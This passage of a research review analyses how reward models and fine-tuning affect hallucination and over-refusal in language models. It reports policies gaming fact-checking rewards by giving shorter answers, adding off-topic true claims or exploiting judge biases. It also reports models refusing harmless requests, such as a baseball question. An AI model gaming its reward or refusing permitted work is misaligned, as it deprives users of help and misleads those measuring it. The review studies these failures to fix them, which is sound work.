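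The evidence against the helpfulness judge is indirect, because Lin and colleagues didn't test how it scored false claims. They trained the same SFT model with DPO on two sets of pairs. Training for helpfulness lowered FActScore on biographies and training for factuality raised it, so the choice of pairs clearly mattered. The sets also differed in size, with 18,454 pairs for helpfulness and 3,315 for factuality.

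Amatya and colleagues retrained four of these models with substitutes for the reward models, which Lin and colleagues hadn't released. Ordinary DPO lowered FActScore on biographies by 2.3 points, almost the same drop as in the original, and also lowered it on the other two sets. FLAME's benefits replicated less well. It scored 2.6 points higher than ordinary training on biographies but won only 37.7% of comparisons against it, compared with 51.2% in the original. The substitute reward models may account for some of the shortfall, and each model was trained only once.

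They also applied the recipe to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. The share of supported claims did not rise significantly on either biographies or Alpaca Fact.

### Preferring truer answers can also increase hallucination

If hallucination grew only because judges overrated false claims, training a model to prefer more accurate answers should reduce it. A pilot study in *FLAME* tested this with Llama 2 7B. The model wrote biographies of 495 people from memory, then wrote them again with Wikipedia passages in the prompt. Lin and colleagues used these biographies for SFT and DPO, then tested each model on 183 other people. Only the model in the table's second row had Wikipedia passages during the test.

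| Model | FActScore | True facts | False facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, from memory | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Pretrained, with Wikipedia passages | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT on biographies written from memory | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| DPO on biographies written from memory, ranked by FActScore | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| SFT on biographies written with passages | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| The same, then DPO preferring them to biographies from memory | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

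Training the model to prefer the biographies written with passages cut its FActScore from 35.7% to 23.5%, even though those biographies were much more accurate on average than the ones they were compared with. Lin and colleagues suggest that the passages contained facts the model didn't know. Learning facts about a few hundred people doesn't help a model write about anyone else, but it can learn to include the same kind of detail, which it has to invent when it doesn't have the passages.

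Length bias in the pairs is an unlikely explanation. On the test names, the pretrained model made slightly fewer claims per biography with passages (34.5) than without them (36.4), while the DPO model made 47.6.

The pilot is an imperfect test because its labels always favored the biography written with passages, even when the one written from memory was more accurate. DPO can also behave unpredictably on answers that the policy would rarely write, whether or not the policy has learned the facts in them. A cleaner version would keep only the pairs in which the preferred biography also had the higher FActScore.

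Hallucination can still increase when the reward model judges truth correctly on average, and even when there is no reward model. The pretrained 70-billion-parameter model had a FActScore of 53.1% when its prompt included five example biographies. SFT on human answers made the biographies longer and lowered the score to 44.7%. When SFT instead used the model's own answers to factual prompts, the score was 49.5%.

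PPO and GRPO are less exposed to this problem because they score the policy's own answers. DPO is exposed when the preferred answers come from people, a stronger model or a model with access to documents.

### A formal model of a policy that settles on falsehoods

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory in which a policy can settle on false answers even though the reward model favours true ones. The policy chooses between a truthful answer, which the reward model approves with probability *p_T*, and a fluent but false one, approved with probability *p_F*. The theory treats the policy as an agent with a belief θ about the chance that the false answer is approved. The agent assumes that the truthful answer's chance is 1 − θ, as if fluency and truth were opposite ends of one scale.

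If the policy gives the false answer a share *s* of the time, the belief that best fits the feedback is

$$\theta=s\,p_F+(1-s)(1-p_T)$$

The agent chooses the false answer when θ is above one half. Suppose the reward model approves the truthful answer 90% of the time and the false one 60% of the time. A policy that always gives the false answer arrives at θ = 0.6. It then estimates that the reward model would approve the truthful answer only 40% of the time, so it never switches. A policy that always gives the truthful answer arrives at θ = 0.1 and also never switches.

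When *p_T* is above one half and *p_F* is below it, the truthful answer is the only one the policy can settle on in the long run. If both are below one half, the policy can alternate between the two answers forever. An agent that kept a separate estimate for each answer would choose the truthful one whenever *p_T* exceeded *p_F*.

These results depend on the two chances adding up to one, which makes 50% a special value. PPO, GRPO and DPO don't rely on this assumption. They respond to differences between scores, so in this example a policy that sometimes gives each answer would shift towards the truthful one. A policy that never gave the truthful answer could get stuck, but a better belief about approval wouldn't be enough to fix that.

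Xu and colleagues tested the theory on six language models, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2, without training any of them. Each model repeatedly chose between agreeing with a user's factual error and correcting it, and its prompt showed the outcomes of the last ten rounds. The models' choices broadly matched the predictions. They settled on correcting the error when that was usually rewarded and agreement usually wasn't, gave mixed results when both were usually rewarded, and switched often when neither was.

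Simply repeating whatever was just rewarded, and switching otherwise, would produce a similar pattern. The tests also concerned sycophancy. For hallucination, the paper relies on its equations being the same. The theory therefore describes a possible mechanism that nobody has yet shown operating in reward-model training.

### How well newer reward models judge facts

*RewardBench 2* contains the broadest of these audits. Its factuality section has 475 prompts from real users, each with one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones, so guessing would score 25%. Language models wrote the answers, sometimes with instructions to include subtle errors, and an answer was labeled only if two other language models agreed on whether it was accurate. The table shows how often each of several judges scored the accurate answer highest.

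| Judge | Accuracy on factuality |
|---|---|
| LMUnit, based on Qwen 2.5 (72 billion parameters) | 87.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4, prompted as a judge | 82.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted as a judge | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 69.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a judge | 67.4% |

These results are from 2025, and current language models may well be better judges. The second model in the table, which Lamparth and colleagues used in their length-penalty experiment, ranked an inaccurate answer first on about 15% of prompts. Its accuracy on single pairs is higher, about 95% if its three comparisons on each prompt are independent and somewhat lower if its mistakes cluster on hard prompts. The earlier example of a judge with 95% accuracy showed that this may not be enough under strong optimisation.

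Accuracy on these questions helps predict how well a reward model picks the best of several answers on other tasks. When 113 reward models each chose from 16 answers, the benchmark's factuality section correlated more closely with the results than any other section. The benchmark predicted results much less well when the reward models were used for PPO training, partly because of the mismatches between reward model and policy described above.

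Some of the reward models' apparent errors are due to wrong labels in the benchmark. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used a statistical method from educational testing to find suspicious labels, and examined 20 from the factuality section. About half were wrong. In one case, a user had asked for a description of a frozen Venusian planet, and the answer labelled as best mostly objected that Venus is hot. Ten wrong labels would be about 2% of the section, too few to explain most of the reward models' errors, though the method may have missed others.

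A judge can also notice a factual error and give it too little weight. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a case in which correcting a factual error in an answer raised its score from a language model judge by only 0.1. The paper suggests that the judge gave more weight to thorough coverage than to accuracy. This is a single example, but a reward that did the same would favour the kind of long, partly invented biography that Llama 2 wrote after DPO for helpfulness.

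## Fact-checking programs used as the judge

A fact-checking program can look up claims whose accuracy a reward model could only estimate. Kang and colleagues found such a program too slow to use during reinforcement learning, but Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, built one fast enough to use as the judge. The policy they trained still learned to raise its score in ways that made its answers worse.

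### How VeriScore checks an answer

The program is a faster version of VeriScore, which Song, Kim and Iyyer introduced in *VERISCORE* (2024). It works in three steps:

1. A language model goes through the answer one sentence at a time and lists the claims. It also sees a few neighbouring sentences, so it can replace "he" with a name. It skips advice, opinions and fiction.
2. The program enters each claim into Google and keeps the titles and snippets of up to ten results.
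3. A language model reads these results and marks the claim as supported or unsupported.

A claim marked "unsupported" is not necessarily false. When people checked 320 claims against their search results, 55% were supported, 3% were contradicted and the rest were left unsettled. For example, VeriScore rejected the claim that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era because no search snippet mentioned these details together.

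Amatya and colleagues compared VeriScore's verdicts on 300 claims with those of two human annotators. Where the annotators agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Training on this score therefore rewards a policy for avoiding true claims that are hard to confirm, as well as false ones.

The original program takes about two minutes per answer. Chen and colleagues cut this to under five seconds, mostly by checking all the claims in parallel.

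### Two ways to exploit the score

The obvious reward is precision, which FActScore also uses. It is the number of supported claims *F* divided by the total number of claims *T*, and a policy can raise it by making fewer claims.

Selecting answers for precision has the same effect. Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on the most precise of ten sampled answers to each question. Average precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. Chance probably contributed to the drop. If each claim has a 45% chance of being supported, an answer with two claims scores 100% about one time in five, while an answer with forty claims practically never does. The most precise of ten answers will therefore often be a short one, even if short answers are no more accurate on average.

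A policy can also change the subject. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked a model "Who is Leon Wildes?" It replied that he was an immigration attorney, added that details about his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and precise but contained almost nothing about Wildes. *Core* (2024) found a related weakness in fact-checking scores, which are often high for obvious or repetitive text.

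### The repaired reward

Chen and colleagues combined three terms:

$$r=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{answer beats the starting model's}]$$

The first term measures precision and the second measures detail. The third adds μ if a language model judge rates the answer better than one the starting model wrote. The judge compares the answers on relevance and general quality, and is instructed not to verify facts. An answer in the wrong format scores −1.

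The table compares three answers with λ and μ both at 0.1, assuming that only the second one beats the starting model's answer.

| Answer | Plain precision | First term | Detail | Relevance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One claim, true | 100% | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.57 |
| 50 claims, 40 true, on topic | 80% | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 1.26 |
| 50 claims, all true, off topic | 100% | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0 | 1.37 |

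Plain precision gives the one-fact answer a higher score than the answer with 40 true claims, while the full formula gives it a lower one. Much of this reversal comes from the 1 in the denominator, which is there to prevent division by zero. It also halves the score of an answer with a single true claim but barely changes the score of a long one.

The last row shows that an off-topic answer can still score higher than a relevant one if it is accurate enough, because with μ = 0.1 the relevance bonus is worth only about ten points of precision.

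### Results on six benchmarks

The policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which learned to reason in writing before answering. Chen and colleagues trained it with SFT on about 3,000 synthetic questions, then with a variant of GRPO on another 4,000. The table shows each measure before and after both stages. The win rate is against the starting model, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Benchmark | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
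|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 60.0% → 79.4% | 36.8 → 37.2 | 65.2% |
| FAVA | 48.3% → 70.3% | 30.7 → 30.8 | 51.3% |
| AlpacaFact | 60.2% → 79.7% | 30.7 → 36.9 | 50.4% |
| Biography | 25.9% → 47.1% | 10.3 → 14.8 | 59.8% |
| Factory-Hard | 22.2% → 54.8% | 7.8 → 20.2 | 47.1% |
| FactBench-Hard | 53.3% → 77.1% | 28.3 → 34.3 | 52.8% |
| Average, as reported | 45.0% → 68.1% | 23.5 → 29.0 | 54.4% |

The hallucination rate here is the share of claims without support, and it fell by 23.1 percentage points on average. The reported rise in detail is 23%. (The six starting values for detail average 24.1, not 23.5, which would make the rise about 20%.)

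Answers on LongFact and FAVA gained almost no detail, while answers on Factory-Hard, a set of difficult questions, gained the most. Factory-Hard was also the only benchmark where the trained model won less than half of the comparisons, which may mean that some of the added facts were irrelevant.

The printed example, a question about Bellevue Hospital in New York, suggests what the model learned in training. The starting model invented a founder and listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as one of the hospital's psychiatrists. The trained model named no people but gave the street address and the correct founding year.

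DPO on pairs ranked by precision reached nearly the same precision, 67.8%, but its answers won only 37.8% of comparisons. The answers in each pair were similar in length, so a preference for short answers in the data can't explain the drop.

### Changing the terms

These runs changed only the weights on detail (λ) and relevance (μ). None of them removed the precision term.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
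|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

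The main results come from the fourth row, which has no separate detail term. Answers still became more detailed with precision as the only reward, probably because of the 1 in the denominator. So the final runs don't show answers shrinking. The evidence for that exploit comes from the SFT stage, from what Chen and colleagues say about their other experiments, and from other research groups.

The table shows the drift off topic. Adding the detail term without the relevance term raised both precision and detail but lowered the win rate to 36.9%. Chen and colleagues found more general statements in the answers that were true but less pertinent. With the relevance term and a small weight on detail, the win rate stayed above 50%, but it fell below 50% again when that weight was ten times larger.

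### The same checker in training and testing

Training used the fast version of VeriScore, and the final tests used the original with different language models. Changing the models guards against the quirks of any one model, but both versions search Google and count claims they can't confirm as unsupported. Some of the measured gain could therefore come from the trained model making claims that are easier to confirm. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and they did not have people check the results because of the cost.

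Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce the method with a tenth of the training used in the original work. Precision on biographies rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, and the number of supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. The reward stayed flat throughout, so the run is weak evidence of what full training would do.

They also confirmed that the reward tends to rise with the number of true but irrelevant claims in a biography. Such claims appeared in 36% of this model's biographies and in 36–46% of those from the other methods that produced long answers. The reward therefore gives a policy an incentive to add filler, but this short run doesn't show that the policy added more because of it.

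### An all-or-nothing reward

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* replaces the graded score with a single verdict on the whole answer. A program retrieves passages from web pages collected in advance for each prompt. A language model then compares the answer with these passages and gives 0 if anything in the answer contradicts them and 1 otherwise, so a claim that the passages don't mention doesn't lower the score.

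The researchers trained two Qwen3 models with GRPO, using either this reward or a graded VeriScore reward. The table gives the share of false claims in long answers, the share of short questions answered wrongly, and the AlpacaEval score for chat quality.

| Model | Reward | False claims | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No further training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
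| Qwen3-8B | Graded | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | All-or-nothing | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | No further training | 66.2% | 68.7% | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Graded | 46.9% | 62.2% | 38.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | All-or-nothing | 37.7% | 41.9% | 43.0 |

In biographies, the larger model went from making 30.0 claims per answer to 13.6 under the all-or-nothing reward. The number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 to 8.6), so nearly all the claims it dropped were wrong.

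The paper describes no relevance term in its graded version, so this isn't a test against the full reward from Chen and colleagues. In their experiments, rewarding precision without relevance had already lowered win rates.

A coarse score may be harder to exploit because it ignores most differences between answers. If the score can only be 0 or 1, all answers without a detected error get the same multiplier at the penalised optimum. Their probabilities relative to one another therefore stay as they were in the starting model, regardless of style, topic or detail. A graded score changes these relative probabilities whenever one answer scores even slightly higher than another.

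An answer with 40 true claims out of 50 has a precision of 80%, and adding 50 irrelevant true claims would raise it to 90%. Under the all-or-nothing reward, the answer scores 0 with or without the added claims if the checker catches any of its errors.

GRPO can also magnify trivial gaps between graded scores. The version in this paper divides each answer's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four of eight answers score 0.80 and the other four score 0.81 because the checker scores their wording slightly higher. After the division, this gap has the same effect on training as a gap between 0 and 1. If all eight answers score 1, the policy learns nothing from them, which is the right outcome. But it also learns nothing when all eight contain an error, as may often happen with hard questions.

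Making the reward coarser wasn't enough to preserve chat quality, which still fell when the researchers turned VeriScore into a yes-or-no reward with a cutoff at 50% precision. Quality also fell with a graded reward that counted only contradicted claims as errors, because the policy added less relevant true statements. When the language model that gave the all-or-nothing verdicts instead rated answers from 0 to 10, the policy learned to exploit that model's bias toward certain styles. The benefit seems to come from judging the whole answer and giving no partial credit.

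The reward still favours short answers. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of passing the check, an answer with 10 claims passes 60% of the time and one with 50 claims only 8%. Answering "I don't know" always passes. In one experiment, the policy wrote overly short, uninformative answers when the KL penalty was 0.001. Raising the penalty to 0.003 prevented this.

### Training that makes models too cautious

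Other groups have found a much larger loss of detail. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the pretrained model Qwen2.5-14B with a small reward model that estimated whether each claim was true. When this was the only factual reward, precision on a set of Wikipedia-based questions rose from 43.5% to 72.4%. Recall, which here measures how close an answer comes to containing 32 supported claims, fell from 66.1% to 36.9%. On LongFact, the trained model's answers won only 36.8% of comparisons with the starting model's answers.

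To fix this, they made a checklist for each question by sampling eight answers from the starting model and keeping the important claims that Wikipedia supported. They then rewarded the policy for including those claims. With this reward added, precision was 55.2%, recall was 68.1% and the win rate on LongFact was 94.6%. The checklist contains only facts that the starting model could already state, so the policy doesn't have to invent anything to cover it.

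Rewarding the answers a judge prefers may not restore detail. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a policy that avoided errors by giving brief or uninformative answers. The researchers added a bonus for answers that a language model judged more informative than the starting model's, but the number of claims didn't meaningfully increase. They suspect the judge kept preferring the short answers because the longer ones contained so many errors. Rewarding the number of claims relative to the starting model's answer did make the policy write more.

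An all-or-nothing reward can also cause excessive caution. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a reward that gave an answer 1 only if it had no unsupported or contradictory sentences. It compared this with a reward based on a checklist, written by other language models, of points a good answer should cover, and with a weighted sum of both rewards and a small relevance bonus. In the table, coverage is the checklist score, and the last column is the win rate against a fixed opponent on creative-writing prompts.

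| Model | Reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Coverage | Claims per answer | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | No further training | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 20.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | All-or-nothing | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 10.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Checklist only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | Weighted sum | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 29.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | No further training | 20.6% | 36.4% | 19.4 | 4.6% |
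| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | All-or-nothing | 51.2% | 16.3% | 8.6 | 1.6% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Checklist only | 14.9% | 52.8% | 34.5 | 5.6% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Weighted sum | 38.2% | 46.1% | 17.8 | 5.8% |

Within each model, the runs differed only in the reward, so the strict reward caused the loss of coverage. The strict reward also roughly halved Qwen3-4B's win rate on creative writing, where there is little to fact-check. In early runs with the Llama model, answers shrank so quickly that the researchers added a penalty for very short ones.

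The result seems to conflict with *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, which also used Qwen3-4B and found no loss of chat quality. The most obvious difference is the treatment of claims that the evidence doesn't settle. Wang and colleagues scored an answer 0 if it contained even one such claim, while the other reward didn't penalize them. Under the strict rule, every additional sentence risks a score of 0, even if it is true. But the two studies also used different prompts, checkers and training settings, and nobody has changed only the rule on unsettled claims while keeping everything else the same.

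## Refusals learned from safety ratings

A policy can also become too cautious about harm and refuse requests it could safely answer. This over-refusal differs from abstention, in which the model declines because it doesn't know the answer. Over-refusal appeared as soon as developers began training chatbots on people's judgements of harm. The best experiments trace much of it to reward models that scored needless refusals too highly, but it also appears in models trained without a reward model.

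### Ratings that favoured evasive replies

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an early chatbot trained to be both useful and safe. Crowdworkers talked to language models and saw two replies at every turn. Some asked for help and picked the more helpful reply. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour, known as red-teaming, and picked the more harmful reply, so training treated the other reply as the better one. The first batch of data had 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harm.

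An evasive reply such as "I can't answer that" nearly always counts as the better of two replies under this procedure, because it is hardly ever the more harmful one. The reward model's training data also contained few skilful answers to harmful requests, because each conversation continued from the more harmful reply and so tended to get worse. The skilful answer the researchers had in mind, which they call "hostage negotiation", explains the problem with the request and tries to talk the user out of it.

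Many of the researchers' early policies gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. On red-teaming prompts, the policies' scores had risen to the top of the range in the comparison data, while their helpfulness scores were still in the ordinary range. The researchers concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness.

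*Constitutional AI* (2022), a later paper by the same group, attributes the evasiveness more directly to the ratings, stating that crowdworkers had rewarded evasive responses to harmful inputs. It adds that the assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions, and that one objectionable request could make it evasive for the rest of the conversation.

A reward model trained mainly on harmlessness did much worse than chance at predicting which reply people found more helpful, so it must have tended to prefer the less helpful one. But the researchers didn't test the explanation by collecting new harm ratings and retraining with them. They partly solved the problem by using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning, so the balance of prompts matters, but how much the ratings themselves contributed remains uncertain.

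### Llama 2's two reward models

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chatbot, describes training one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, because a single model might struggle to learn both. For safety, raters wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe behaviour and used written guidelines to pick the safest reply. Under those guidelines, a good reply would go beyond refusing by dealing with any immediate danger, explaining the risks and then giving further information if possible.

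Both reward models gave scores between 0 and 1. PPO used only one of the two scores for each answer:

$$R=\begin{cases}R_{\text{safety}} & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky, or if } R_{\text{safety}}<0.15\\[2pt] R_{\text{helpful}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

(Meta then rescaled the result to balance it against the KL penalty.) Helpfulness counts only if the prompt is untagged and the answer doesn't look unsafe.

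Suppose a user asks for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a kind of sweet. A good recipe might score 0.9 for helpfulness but only 0.10 for safety, because the word "crack" lowers the safety model's score. Its reward is then 0.10. A refusal that scores 0.95 for safety and 0.2 for helpfulness has a reward of 0.2, so training favours the refusal.

Meta reports that on its safety test set, 89% of the answers below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe (precision), and the threshold flagged 55% of all unsafe answers (recall). About 44% of the answers in Meta's safety data were unsafe. If the test set had the same share, the threshold wrongly flagged about 5% of safe answers. At that rate, if only 1% of answers were unsafe, roughly nine in ten flagged answers would be safe. The real share is probably lower, since everyday prompts are less confusing than ones written to provoke unsafe answers.

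To measure over-refusal, Meta trained six versions of the model on different amounts of safety data, from none to all of its roughly 100,000 examples, and kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples in each. False refusals became more common as the safety data increased. On ordinary prompts they remained rare, at about 0.05% even with all the safety data. They were much more common on 210 borderline prompts that Meta had chosen because they looked dangerous but weren't.

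The average score from the helpfulness reward model stayed constant across the six versions, so a developer watching that score would have missed the change. However, these runs don't isolate the effect of the safety reward model, because they followed the training recipe for supervised fine-tuning and varied the amount of safety data.

Meta also found a source of false refusals other than the reward model. In a technique called context distillation, the model answers a prompt that has an added instruction to be safe and responsible, then learns to give the same answer without the instruction. Applying this to harmless prompts led to more false refusals, so Meta limited it to adversarial prompts. For those prompts, Meta kept the distilled answer only if the safety reward model scored it higher than the original answer.

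### Rules in place of ratings

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence on how a safety reward affects refusals. It compares safety ratings from people with a reward computed from written rules.

They began with a policy on erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. It assigns each request one of three responses:

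- Comply, for harmless requests, including those that mention a dangerous subject.
- Hard refusal, a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help.
- Soft refusal, mostly for self-harm, which declines but acknowledges the user's distress.

They then broke these responses down into 21 "propositions", which are true-or-false statements about an answer. Examples are "contains a short apology", "criticises the user's request" and "provides a complete and accurate response". Different propositions are desirable for different requests. For instance, a hard refusal should include an apology but should not criticise the user.

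A language model acts as the grader. It reads the prompt, the answer and one proposition, and replies "yes" or "no". The probability it gives to "yes" becomes a number φ between 0 and 1. Some further numbers combine several propositions, such as the probability that the answer is an ideal hard refusal. The total reward is a weighted sum added to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

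$$R_{\text{total}}(x,y)=R_{\text{helpful}}(x,y)+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

To set the weights *w*, a language model wrote four answers of differing quality to each of about 6,700 prompts, and the rules determined their order. For each pair, the weights are fitted to lower

$$\max\bigl(0,\;1+R_{\text{total}}(\text{worse})-R_{\text{total}}(\text{better})\bigr)$$

This loss is zero once the better answer leads by at least one point. Suppose the helpfulness model scores a good answer to a safe request at 1.0 and a refusal at 0.7. The lead is 0.3, so the loss is 0.7. If the rules subtract one point for refusing, the lead grows to 1.3 and the loss falls to zero. Each type of response has about 20 weights, so fitting them takes a few minutes on a laptop. The researchers used only 518 human-labelled answers to improve the grader's instructions.

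### Three safety signals compared

Mu and colleagues trained three policies with PPO. One used only helpfulness data, one added human safety ratings and one added the rules. Researchers on the team judged the answers without knowing which policy produced them. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two preceding columns. XSTest is a public set of harmless prompts with alarming words. The WildChat prompts are real requests that a moderation program marked as unsafe.

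| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | Combined score | XSTest: not refused | WildChat: no unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 | 99.5% | 69.3% |
| Human safety ratings added | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 | 95.5% | 99.8% |
| Rules added | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 | 99.5% | 96.0% |

The policy trained on human ratings was the safest of the three policies compared, but it refused about 15% of safe requests, five times as many as the policy trained on rules. It answered a question about how best to steal a base in baseball with an apology and a refusal.

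The combined scores understate how much safety training achieved. The gap between 97.1 and 95.8 is within statistical error, yet the helpfulness-only policy gave unsafe answers to almost a third of the WildChat requests. One reason is that 283 of the 353 prompts in the human evaluation were harmless, and the standard errors suggest that the safety rate covers harmless prompts too. If so, the 97.3% safety rate for rules means about ten unsafe answers, presumably mostly to the 70 requests that called for a refusal.

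In an automated test on 1,338 other prompts, the rules policy again refused fewer safe requests than the human-ratings policy (5% versus 16%). That test used the same propositions as the training reward, so the blind human evaluation is better evidence.

These runs also differed in their SFT examples. To isolate the effect of the reward, Mu and colleagues added the rules to the reward for a smaller policy trained on human ratings, without changing the SFT data or the prompts. Over-refusals fell by 16 percentage points and the combined score rose from 85.7 to 93.9. Adding the rules to another overcautious reward model, trained on outdated safety data, cut over-refusals by 10 points and raised the combined score from 87.7 to 94.2. In both cases, the original reward must have caused much of the over-refusal.

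### What happens when the grader is weak

How well the rules work depends on the model that applies them. Mu and colleagues tested grader models of four sizes, the largest comparable to GPT-4. In this table, a ranking error is a comparison in which a flawed answer received a higher total reward than the ideal one.

| Grader | Training compute, relative to the largest | Propositions judged correctly | Ranking errors where the ideal is a hard refusal | Ranking errors on safe requests |
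|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 0.001% | 44% | 5.2% | 32.7% |
| Small | 0.1% | 68% | 0.9% | 17.3% |
| Medium | 0.5% | 75% | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| Large | 100% | 94% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

Weak graders made most of their errors on safe requests, and so did the policies trained with them. As the grader got larger, over-refusals fell and safety stayed about the same. The researchers changed the grader's accuracy in steps and kept the rest of the training the same, so this is strong evidence that grader errors cause over-refusal.

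Even the largest grader recognised refusals more accurately (98%) than complete and correct answers (83%). A safety judge can easily detect a refusal, but it is harder to judge whether the model should have helped and whether it helped well.

### Missing examples and vague instructions

The human ratings in the comparison were a second attempt. After the first PPO run with human safety data, the policy had a perfect safety score but refused every safe request in the evaluation.

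The reward model scored refusals of safe requests almost as highly as helpful answers because its training data had too few badly rated refusals. For each prompt, annotators collected four replies and rated them from 1 to 7. They were told to collect diverse replies, but not how many of the safe prompts should include a refusal. Only a third of the data on safe prompts contained a badly rated refusal, so well-rated refusals outnumbered badly rated ones by three to one across the safety data.

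A small gap between those scores can be enough to make refusing everything worthwhile. Suppose that on a safe request the reward model scores a helpful answer *g* points above a refusal. On a harmful request it scores the refusal *L* points above a harmful answer. If the policy can't tell the two kinds of request apart perfectly, and a given request has a probability *q* of being harmful, refusing has the higher expected score when

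$$q>\frac{g}{g+L}$$

If *g* and *L* are both 3 points, refusing scores higher on average only when the request is more likely to be harmful than not. If *g* is 0.1 and *L* is still 3, refusing scores higher whenever the chance that the request is harmful is above about 3%.

To fix the data, the researchers replaced one of the less-than-ideal replies to each safe prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. The new reward model scored such refusals lower, and the policy trained on it no longer refused everything. SFT used only the ideal replies, so this change should affect only the reward model. The original imbalance had caused those refusals even though safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data.

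This can happen even when all the annotators' ratings are correct. In another OpenAI experiment, however, some annotators ranking replies to people who mentioned self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help someone in another country. Mu and colleagues attribute both problems to instructions that were not detailed enough. When instructions are vague, annotators rely on their own assumptions, which the reward model also learns.

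Rules avoid some of these problems. If a policy refuses a safe request during training, the grader detects the refusal and lowers the reward at once, even if no one thought to include such an example. But someone must decide in advance what a good answer looks like, which Mu and colleagues expect to be harder for subjective tasks, such as writing a good essay.

### Over-refusal without a reward model

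Supervised fine-tuning can cause over-refusal without a reward model or reinforcement learning. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used only supervised fine-tuning to train three pretrained models with up to 8 billion parameters on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe replies written by GPT-4o. The two larger models then resisted over 90% of harmful requests and the smallest about 75%, but the models also refused more than 20% of harmless requests that looked harmful. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) likewise reports that fine-tuning on refusals blocks most unsafe prompts but leads to false refusals.

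The tendency appeared early in training. Lu and colleagues tracked how likely the smallest model was to refuse three requests: a harmful one, one asking how to eliminate jobs at a company, and one asking what happens when a hurricane forms. For part of the training, the model had about a 10% chance of refusing even the hurricane question, although its actual answers to normal prompts remained good.

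These results show that over-refusal does not always come from a reward model, but the OpenAI runs suggest that SFT data and reward models can both contribute. The medium-sized policy refused about 3% of safe requests after SFT on helpful examples alone, and roughly 10% when the SFT data included human-written safety examples. PPO against the reward model built from human ratings then raised the figure to about 25%. With the rules added to that reward, the policy refused about 8% after PPO.

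### How refusing spreads to similar requests

Lu and colleagues explain the spread with the mathematics of a single training step. Let **g**(*x*) be the gradient of the log-probability of refusing request *x*, that is, the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make that refusal more likely. Training on a harmful request *x* moves the parameters by η**g**(*x*), where η is the learning rate. To first order, the effect on another request *x*′ is

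$$\Delta\log p(\text{refuse}\mid x')\approx\eta\;\mathbf{g}(x')\cdot\mathbf{g}(x)$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning to refuse one request also teaches the model to refuse the other. This effect doesn't depend on how *x*′ is labeled, because *x*′ needn't be in the training data.

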